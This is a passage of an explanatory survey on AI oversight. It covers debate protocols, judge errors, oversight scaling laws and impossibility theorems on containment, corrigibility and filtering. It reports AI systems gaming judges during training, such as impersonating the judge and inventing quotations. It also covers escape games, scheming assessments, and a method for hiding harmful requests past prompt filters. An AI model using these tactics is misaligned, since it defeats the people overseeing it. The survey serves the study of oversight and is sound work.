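To avoid asking all those questions, we would need a description of how the person arrives at an answer. Li and colleagues say we would essentially have to "read the code" behind human judgment, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough. Real people are much more regular than the humans in the lower-bound proof, who can give opposite answers to an arbitrary set of questions and agree about everything else. Someone who has accepted 98 trials with a certain design will probably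 accept the next one. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests studying oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but nobody has yet used this kind of regularity to build a protocol for human judgments.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) weakens the assumption in another way, by having the human oracle digitally sign every question and answer. The prover collects the signed answers and gives a short cryptographic proof that they are genuine and lead to the claimed result. The checker doesn't need to ask the human anything, and the method works even when every answer must be right. Everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret.

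This helps a lot when many people need to check the same work, or when the oracle is a database that can easily answer a million questions. It doesn't reduce the overseer's work, because someone must still answer each question once and sign the answer. The tree in which everything must be true still requires 970,299 signed judgments.

A learned predictor is the one stand-in for human judgment whose code we can read. Chiesa and colleagues cite existing methods for proving that a neural network, including a large language model, produced a particular output. If everyone agreed to let a trained predictor answer the bottom questions, the black-box limit would no longer apply, because the checker could verify the predictor's calculations directly. Such a proof would show what the predictor outputs, but the overseer would still need to ask people whether they agree with it.

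## Judges who make mistakes

The guarantees for debate assume that the judge answers small questions correctly and that the debaters know what the judge will accept. Real judges sometimes get small questions wrong, and real debaters have to learn what a judge accepts by arguing and seeing who wins. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that drops both assumptions.

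### Learning from verdicts alone

The model treats debate as *online learning*, in which a learner faces questions one at a time and must answer each before getting any feedback. Each round has four steps:

1. A yes-or-no question arrives.
2. Alice proposes an answer.
3. Alice and Bob take turns giving arguments, Alice for her answer and Bob against it.
4. They see the judge's verdict, "yes" or "no".

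Nobody ever shows them the right answer. Their score is the number of rounds in which Alice proposed a wrong one.

The judge follows a fixed rule that turns a question and a list of arguments into a verdict. The debaters know a class of possible rules but not which one this judge uses. The right answer is the one a debater can defend against every possible reply. In a debate with one argument each, y is the right answer to x if there is an argument p such that, for every reply r, the verdict v(x, p, r) is y. A judge who follows the rule perfectly can therefore still give a verdict that differs from the right answer if a debater chooses a poor argument.

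In earlier analyses, each debater gets a reward for winning. Lechner and colleagues show that this gives Bob no useful guidance. If Alice always has the right answer and a perfect argument, Bob loses every round whatever he does, so all his strategies, including always conceding, have the same worst case.

In one example, Alice has two possible arguments about a single question. One settles the question. If she uses the other, the judge believes whatever Bob replies. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument, and keeps both for as long as she wins. One time in four, she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and if Bob always concedes, she keeps winning with them. Over 1,000 rounds, this leads to at least 250 mistakes on average. If Bob instead minimises his *regret*, which counts only the losses he could have avoided, he objects every time, and the average falls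 to at most 1.5 mistakes in total.

### When cooperating debaters do better

Minimising regret can also fail. Suppose there is one special question on which the judge gives the right verdict whatever the debaters argue. There are also infinitely many other questions, all with the right answer "no". For each of these, Alice must choose between two arguments, and if she picks the wrong one, Bob can get the judge to say "yes". She can't know which argument is right for a new question, so she loses half the rounds on average over a series of new questions.

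Since Alice can't improve on that worst case, tossing a coin every time the special question comes up doesn't make it worse. But if the special question comes up in every round, the coin gives the wrong answer half the time. Debaters who share the aim of making few mistakes would copy the judge's first verdict and make at most one mistake.

This example is weaker evidence against ordinary debate than it sounds. It shows that Alice can behave foolishly while minimising worst-case regret, but not that she has to. An opposed Alice who copied the first verdict would have the same worst case and make at most one mistake. "Cooperating" here also means that both debaters want the right answer, though two systems could also cooperate to fool the judge. Irving and colleagues made the debaters opponents because an overseer can't assume that both want the right answer.

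### What a wrong verdict costs

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the *debate learning dimension*, d, as the lowest limit on mistakes that a strategy without random choices can guarantee. They calculate it from a tree of all the ways the debates could go. They then ask what happens if up to k of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

A numerical example shows how their construction works. Suppose the question in every round is whether the same bridge design has a fatal flaw, and there are 20 possible arguments. If the design is sound, the judge always says "no". If it has a flaw, exactly one argument reveals it, and the judge says "yes" whenever either debater presents that argument.

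The debaters can present two arguments per round, so all 20 take ten rounds. If Alice alternates between "yes" and "no" in those rounds, she makes five mistakes whatever the truth is, and after that she knows the answer. No strategy without random choices can guarantee fewer mistakes, so d is 5.

If the judge may wrongly say "no" to the revealing argument up to ten times, the debaters must present each argument 11 times before they can rule it out. This takes 20 × 11 / 2 = 110 rounds. Alice's answer in each round is wrong either if the design is sound or if it has a flaw, so her mistakes in the two cases add up to 110. She therefore makes at least 55 mistakes in one of the cases, 50 more than if the judge gave no wrong verdicts. With up to k wrong verdicts, the number rises from d to d(k + 1).

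Random choices can lower the average number of mistakes, but Lechner and colleagues prove that in cases like this every strategy makes on the order of dk mistakes. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average for any class of judges. It runs 4k copies of a learner designed for a perfect judge and proposes the answer that most copies give. One randomly chosen copy picks the arguments and receives the verdict, so at least three quarters of the copies never receive a wrong verdict.

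In ordinary online learning, the learner is told the answer after each round, but up to k of these answers may be wrong. If L measures the difficulty of the problem, as d does for debate, the number of mistakes is at most k + O(√(kL) + L). For example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 rounds have wrong feedback, L and d are both 5, and the hidden constant is 1. The ordinary bound is then about 1,076 mistakes, or 1.1% of rounds, which is close to the 1% rate of wrong feedback. In the bridge example, the number of mistakes is at least 5,005, or about 5%.

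Wrong verdicts can also make feedback useless. Suppose that every question has the same right answer, and that for each question the judge gives the right verdict for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Debaters who choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, the chance of a right verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, no better than a coin toss. Over 3,000 rounds, that random third is about 1,000 rounds, and the debaters make about 1,500 mistakes. If the debaters saw the answers instead of verdicts, with a random third of them wrong, the majority answer would soon be the right one.

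### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Lechner and colleagues chose these examples to be difficult, so they don't show how well oversight works in practice. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure that with games between a *Guard*, which stands for the overseer, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat oversight. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard wins with probability

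1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Each language model has a general rating, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Each model also has separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line and level off once it has mastered the game. A simple counting game followed this pattern.

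Debate looked promising because greater capability helped judges but hardly helped debaters. In a game about hidden faults in code, greater capability helped the attackers more, because they wrote working faults more often, not because they hid them better.

Engels and colleagues then considered *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game over an equally capable Houdini, and each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game. The Guard has a 50% chance of beating a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each step has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 52%. Without the initial advantage,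 adding steps only lowers the overall chance.

Their estimates for a gap of 400 general Elo points use the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
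| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time in debate, while random players almost never win the other games, so the figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks. All four numbers come from lines fitted to single games between models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody ran the chains of oversight. The Houdinis misbehaved only because they were instructed to. The estimates are useful for comparing games, but they don't measure the chance of controlling a real system.

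### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading questions. Debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but some of that benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the text.

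Carro and colleagues' own experiments had 507 participants and no hidden text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

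| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, each person judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant. However, only about 90 people judged alone, and their accuracy started well below 50%. A group that size would usually score between 40% and 60% by guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects some false beliefs than that it produces reliable verdicts. The voting results come from reanalysing individual judgments, not a separate experiment. When groups discussed the debate before answering again, their accuracy hardly changed.

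Confidence helped predict whether a judgment was right. Across the debate and discussion groups, judgments made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time and made up 28% of all judgments. An overseer could accept these and examine the rest further, although a quarter of the accepted judgments would still be wrong.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway a judge. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, faulty logic or an early framing of the case designed to stick in the judge's mind. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

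Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using a trick. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, so noticing a trick may help people resist it. The average effect of the tricks in this study may be larger than that of a typical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges.

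Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Some of this difference may come from two stories being harder than the others rather than from speaking order, because there were only four stories and the same side spoke first in every version of a story.

People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who focused on matters such as motive. A checklist might help more people focus on physical evidence, but those who already did may have just been more careful readers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which it was hard to give useful help to people who could see the output of an AI system that was usually right.

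### Models as judges

An AI critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models decide whether stronger models had correctly solved 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The judges' score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

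A critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, compared with letting the stronger model defend its own solution. Judges mostly improved by approving fewer wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Exchanges after the first critique had no measurable effect.

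Carro and colleagues also tried using models as judges. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Discussion between copies of the same model could also do harm. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion tended to correct mistakes.

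Training is a harder test of a judge than a single debate, because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout training, judged each solution eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of favourable votes.

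Without an opponent, Alice's rewards rose while her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. In the debate version, Bob criticised each solution and earned the votes that Alice lost. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers instead of a judge.

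The gain at the peak is small, but with Bob, Alice's accuracy stayed near the peak as training continued. This is useful when there is no answer key, because nobody can tell when to stop training. But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. With a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge if there are no limits on them. It is also unclear whether debate would work as well on questions without a definite answer.

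### Small errors in a large body of research

Experiments usually score verdicts one at a time, but some decisions depend on many pieces of work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI systems do the research that shows whether the next, more capable system is safe. Their work produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). The researchers argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the work aren't trying to sabotage it.

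Individual papers may contain errors nobody notices. Training on human approval removes the errors people recognise and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the system under test that it is being tested.

The other danger is that papers can all be wrong together if they share a false assumption, even if each is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how AI systems work.

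Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that the new system is scheming, and that each paper is always reassuring if the system isn't scheming and reassuring half the time if it is. If the papers are independent, all ten would be reassuring about a scheming system once in 1,024 times, so ten reassuring papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers are reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. A scheming system then gets ten reassuring papers with probability 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 10.1%. After ten reassuring papers, the probability of scheming is about 9.2%, more than 90 times the first estimate. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

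Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model share their training and can produce far more papers than people can compare. Later research usually corrects such errors, but a false safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how strongly errors in AI research are correlated.

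Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing forms of debate solve the problem. Some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgments, such as how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. The answers would also be probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Fractional block sensitivity gives a cautious bound that allows for any correlation, so it can't give ten papers the extra weight they would deserve if they were independent.

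### What more judging time would fix

More time helps most with careless mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes between how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a check done correctly misses a false claim 20% of the time, and a person makes a mistake that lets the claim through another 10% of the time. The claim then survives three independent checks 2.7% of the time. If people had enough time to avoid these mistakes, it would survive 0.8% of the time.

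The calculation fails if the checks miss the same things, just as voting fails when errors aren't independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small language models was only slightly more accurate than the best single model (89.61% versus 89.55%), because the best judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from increasing panels of model judges from three to seven. Their human judges did gain from voting, so adding people may help more than adding copies of a model.

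Repetition can't correct a judge who always makes the same mistake. In the bridge example, presenting each argument 11 times was enough because the judge could be wrong at most ten times. If the judge never accepts the revealing argument, the debaters will never learn that the design has a flaw. They need a different judge, or another argument that this judge can follow.

What a judge reads in the extra time also matters. Longer critiques helped Bob exploit the judge in Kenton and colleagues' early trials, whereas a reply from Alice helped the weakened judge. If neither debater understands the question better than the judge, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest finding a better critic.

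There may not be enough time to check all of a large body of research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no published work on how people could oversee very large amounts of AI-written code and experiments. Even unlimited time to read might not help if people read the wrong papers. In the example of the safety assessment, ten more reassuring papers with the same assumption would lower the probability of scheming only from 9.2% to 9.1%. If testing the assumption reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to 1.1%. But somebody has to notice the assumption first, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some links between papers to be unknown.

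## General impossibility theorems and what a partial scheme shows

Better judges and more time would not help if good oversight were impossible in principle. Judging by their titles, several theorems seem to prove that it is, but their assumptions differ greatly. Some assume that a checker must reach a verdict on every possible program. Others assume that people and machines must agree on a great many things at once, or that the checker can see only a system's inputs and outputs. A theorem doesn't rule out an oversight method that doesn't meet its assumptions, although the method may fail for other reasons.

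### Deciding whether any program is safe

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program stops, running it long enough will show this, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no program can solve every case of it.

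Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turn this into a theorem about harm. Suppose a program called Harm could always determine whether running a given program would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could then write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs T on I without any contact with the outside world.
2. If T stops, it does something harmful.

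The new program is harmful if and only if T halts. Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

To apply this to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program on any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain such a machine in every case, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's title makes. They add that approximate solutions with a small error rate remain possible.

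*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the theorem rules out a procedure for checking arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to check particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to check. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also rejects the inference that a machine that could run any program will do so. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program too, but people have reasons for the ones they choose, and engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary ones.

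This is a good answer to the theorem. Even the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can fully control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. The answer is less reassuring for AI agents that constantly write and run new code. Their designers can't check those programs in advance, so something has to check each one as the agent writes it.

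Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, analyses a gatekeeper who has to certify programs as safe. The gatekeeper can prove a violation from a record of it, but can't prove that a program will always behave well from its good behaviour so far. Consider a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. Tests of up to a million steps find nothing wrong with it, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

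A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no gatekeeper who is always right can be much faster than that on every program. Otherwise, a program could run the gatekeeper's method on its own code and then do the opposite of what the method predicts, all within the limit.

In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to cause it. A gatekeeper can also avoid the difficulty by refusing some safe programs. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse.

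*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a system that is safe by construction. A single pass through a neural network always finishes. If the overseer has a program that judges outputs, the system can run it on every output and replace any rejected one with a harmless default. An agent runs the network in a loop that might never end, but adding a counter that stops the loop guarantees that the agent finishes too. The system's safety still depends on the quality of the judging program, and nobody has such a program for contracts or research plans. A machine that computed the overseer's considered judgment would be one.

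### Agents that can consult the overseer's oracle

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no program can determine, for every agent that someone may have tampered with, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. The proof uses the same trick as the proof about harm. Nayebi's summary of this work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes such results as simple reductions that might be folklore.

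Another result, the *oversight-oracle barrier*, is more relevant to considered judgment. Suppose an oversight method could solve Turing's halting problem for every ordinary program. An agent that could consult the same method would no longer be an ordinary program, and the method couldn't always determine whether that agent would misbehave. A more powerful method would have the same trouble with agents that could consult it. Nayebi applies this result to methods including iterated amplification and debate, and concludes that none of them can certify absolute safety over unlimited time.

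The barrier concerns agents that can consult the oracle. If only the overseer can, it doesn't apply.

J can run into a similar problem, even though all its files are finite. Suppose a program D queries J with "Will D cause harm?" and causes harm only when J returns "no". If the overseer answers the question by simulating D, the only fixed point, as with the contrary question, is a J that returns "yes" half the time. That probability is correct, because D causes harm on half of its runs, but it doesn't help anyone predict a particular run. The overseer can avoid this by not giving D access to J, or by running only programs that J consistently rates as safe.

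Apart from such cases, undecidability is not a problem for J, because Turing's theorem is about programs with no limit on memory. A computation that uses m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it hasn't stopped after 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will run forever. Counting that many steps takes about m more bits, so if the computation uses a little less than half a gigabyte, its current state and the counter fit in a one-gigabyte question. An overseer who advances the computation one step and asks J about the rest will then get the right answer about whether it ever stops.

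Nayebi also claims that overseers can check an agent for a fixed number of steps, using a fast randomised test to determine whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. This claim seems too strong. Suppose an agent guesses the solution to a very large Sudoku at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. The probability of a violation is zero only if the puzzle has no solution, so a fast test would make every problem in NP quick to solve, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

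Sampling supports a weaker claim. If an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a violation, we can be about 95% confident that it commits violations in fewer than 0.1% of such runs.

Agarwal notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) that, strictly speaking, undecidability doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For them the relevant limit is computing time. Deciding whether a common type of neural network has even a simple property for all inputs is NP-complete, and known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

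### The cost of agreeing on many values

Even if every program were easy to check, people and AI systems might need too much communication to agree on what counts as good behaviour. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) analyses how much communication N agents, some human and some artificial, need to agree on M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective scores every possible situation from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their expected scores for each objective are very likely to be within ε of one another.

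Nayebi makes this as easy as possible by assuming that the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Even so, there are objectives and starting beliefs for which every method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log₂(1/ε).

This is the number of bits the agents would exchange if every pair had to tell each other a number to within ε for each objective. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01, that is 1,000 × 100 × 6.64, or about 664,000 bits. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, but if that factor is near 1, the messages take up about 83 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph file.

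The bound is therefore a serious obstacle only when the number of objectives is enormous. For example, if a situation has 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations. If each needed its own objective, the same ten agents would have to exchange nearly 10³³ bits.

A stronger bound applies to agents who first reconcile all their beliefs in a particular way, with each message changing those beliefs only gradually. The number of possible situations then matters even with a single objective. If a person and an AI system start with moderately different beliefs about those 10³⁰ situations, they may need to exchange on the order of 10²⁹ bits or more. An overseer who wants a verdict on one contract doesn't need to agree with the AI system about every possible situation, and the proof doesn't cover methods that skip reconciling all beliefs first.

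In another of Nayebi's examples, two agents take more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper limit on the steps one particular method needs, so it doesn't show that a better method would need many steps.

Rare events are a more familiar difficulty, because an agent that learns only by sampling needs about a million samples to see something that happens once in a million cases. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people want, is inevitable somewhere in a very large space of situations. This is convincing for systems that learn only from samples, but a person who can work out from a rule what should happen in a rare case doesn't need to observe one.

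Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values and concentrating on situations where safety is at stake. Nayebi considers the number of values a more fundamental bottleneck than the number of agents, because AI systems need to agree with people but not necessarily with one another. Corrigibility is one proposal for such a set, and Nayebi's version has five objectives. Considered judgment reduces the work in a different way, because the overseer judges each question when it comes up and doesn't have to list every value in advance.

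### Filters that cannot find a hidden message

Cryptography creates another kind of limit because it can make a harmful message look just like a harmless one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads prompts before they reach an untrusted language model. The filter's designers can test prompts on the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model.

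Their main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. If n is 77 and we start from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. If the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody else knows how to find the shortcut, so everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, even if there are a trillion of them.

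The attack then works as follows:

1. The sender encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a time-lock puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The sender uses a language model to write an innocent prompt. Such a model chooses words partly at random, for example between "big" and "large", and the sender lets the hidden bits make these choices.
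3. The untrusted model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. If the sender and the model share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can, even one that is slower than the model.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about filters for a model's outputs. In the theorem, recognizing a harmful output requires solving a puzzle that is too long for any polynomial-time filter. The theorem defines harmfulness using this puzzle, so it is hard to know how much the result applies to real harm.

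These proofs construct the untrusted model as a hard case, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that attacks on cryptographic systems have often looked contrived until someone carried them out. They conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety, and that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment." The first conclusion follows if the guarantee has to cover every possible model. The second is a philosophical interpretation of the theorems, which don't rule out a separate judge that is as powerful as the model or can read its internals.

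A filter could also reword every prompt to destroy hidden messages, but this fails if the message survives the rewording. Ball and colleagues show that any sufficiently robust watermark (a hidden signal that marks text as coming from a particular model) can be used to get messages past filters that make the kinds of edits the watermark survives.

Debate gives the weak judge a strong helper. If the helper, Bob, is as powerful as the untrusted model, he can solve the puzzle and tell the judge what the prompt contains. If Alice disputes his answer to a puzzle with a trillion squarings, they can halve the disputed part about 40 times, until the judge has only one squaring to check.

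A secret key would defeat Bob unless he could find it in the model's internals. In the simplest version, the key is a one-time pad, which is a random string, as long as the message, that the sender uses only once. Without the key, no amount of computing can recover the message, so even a perfect predictor couldn't decode it from the prompt alone.

### Behaviour that fits several aims

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves an impossibility result without using cryptography. If two sets of aims would make a model behave identically in every interaction that a test includes, but differently elsewhere, the test can't reveal which aims the model has. Because the behaviour during the test is the same, each possible test result has the same probability under both sets of aims. Any rule that turns results into a verdict therefore reaches each verdict equally often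 in both cases.

The honest reporter and the human simulator are an example, since they gave the same answers on every training night.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that two such sets of aims are possible. That assumption is plausible for a large model, since a finite test leaves most of its behaviour unexamined. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and doesn't claim that verifying a model's aims is always impossible.

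How differently a model can behave in tests and in real use depends on how well it can tell them apart. Let V be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any kind of action, and let I be the amount of information that the model's observations give about whether it is in a test. If I is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits, then

V ≤ √(2I).

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the idea with an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always mark the safe path in tests, but only half the time in real use. An agent could take a dangerous shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. It would never do this in tests but would do it in half of the real layouts, so V is 0.5. If tests and real use are equally likely, the guardrails give about 0.22 nats of information about which one the agent is in, and the formula limits V to at most 0.66. If the test layouts were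 just like the real ones, the guardrails would give no information (I = 0), so V would have to be zero and the agent would take the shortcut in tests too.

Realistic tests therefore help, but the formula is about averages. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one real conversation in a million, when it sees an input that never appears in tests. V is then only one millionth, so even a very small limit on V can still allow the disaster.

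Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying a model's aims requires evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. Researchers would then have to show that what they find inside corresponds to good aims, which is an open problem.

### What a conditional scheme can refute

All of these theorems have the form "no method that meets conditions C can do task T." If the proof is sound, any scheme that does T must break at least one of the conditions, so it doesn't refute the theorem but shows which condition made T impossible.

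A scheme can, however, refute the looser claims that people base on such theorems. For example, a single exception disproves the claim that no overseer can reliably check a much more capable system by any method. Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result is such an exception, at least in their mathematical model, because a judge limited to polynomial time can rely on the outcome of a debate between systems with unlimited computing power. A gap in capability is therefore not enough to make checking impossible. Anyone who thinks it is impossible has to identify a further obstacle, such as debaters who can't find each other's mistakes.

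Christiano's construction proves that somebody with a perfect predictor could compute the overseer's considered judgment, if the other assumptions hold. It doesn't prove that anybody can actually do so. Under the same assumptions, a proof that no machine could compute the overseer's considered judgment would also show that a perfect predictor is impossible.

Complexity theorists call an argument that turns one problem into another a reduction. A reduction is most useful when the second problem is easier or better understood. Here, much of the difficulty has moved into the predictor, which would have to solve PSPACE problems in a single call.

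The reduction still rules out some explanations of why oversight is hard. The overseer's limited time isn't a fundamental obstacle, since someone who can spend only a few days on each question can still determine the answers to questions that would take them thousands of years. Nobody has to write down a definition of good judgment either. However, the reduction requires a predictor that is good enough on the questions that matter, and it gives no reason to think one can be built.

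A scheme that is too slow to run can also be informative. If a network's inputs are L bits long, an overseer with a judging program could test every one of the 2ᴸ possible inputs, as Melo and colleagues point out. For inputs of 1,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰¹ tests. Nobody could run them all, but because the list is finite, checking this network is decidable. An argument that checking it is impossible would have to be about the amount of computation required. Better methods can reduce that amount, unless somebody proves a lower bound.

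Lower bounds have conditions too, and black-box access is a common one. Agarwal argues that no method of certifying AI systems can be fast while approving every aligned system and no misaligned ones. Part of the argument uses a program that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ. The program counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a checker who can only run them can't tell them apart without trying an input in that range.

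But trying x = 0.05 would distinguish them. The proof avoids this by choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned programs after the checker has chosen its inputs. A checker who is allowed to read the program can look up θ.

Neither the theorems about prompt filters nor those about behaviour that fits several aims cover a checker who reads the model's internals. The ρᵈ lower bound on human judgments treats the person as a black box, so a checker with a good description of how that person judges might need far fewer answers. Better access doesn't guarantee success, though. Nobody can look up a single θ in a network with billions of parameters, and verifying a network's properties is NP-complete even when every parameter is visible.

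### The three schemes and the theorems

| Theorem | Perfect predictor | Iterated amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
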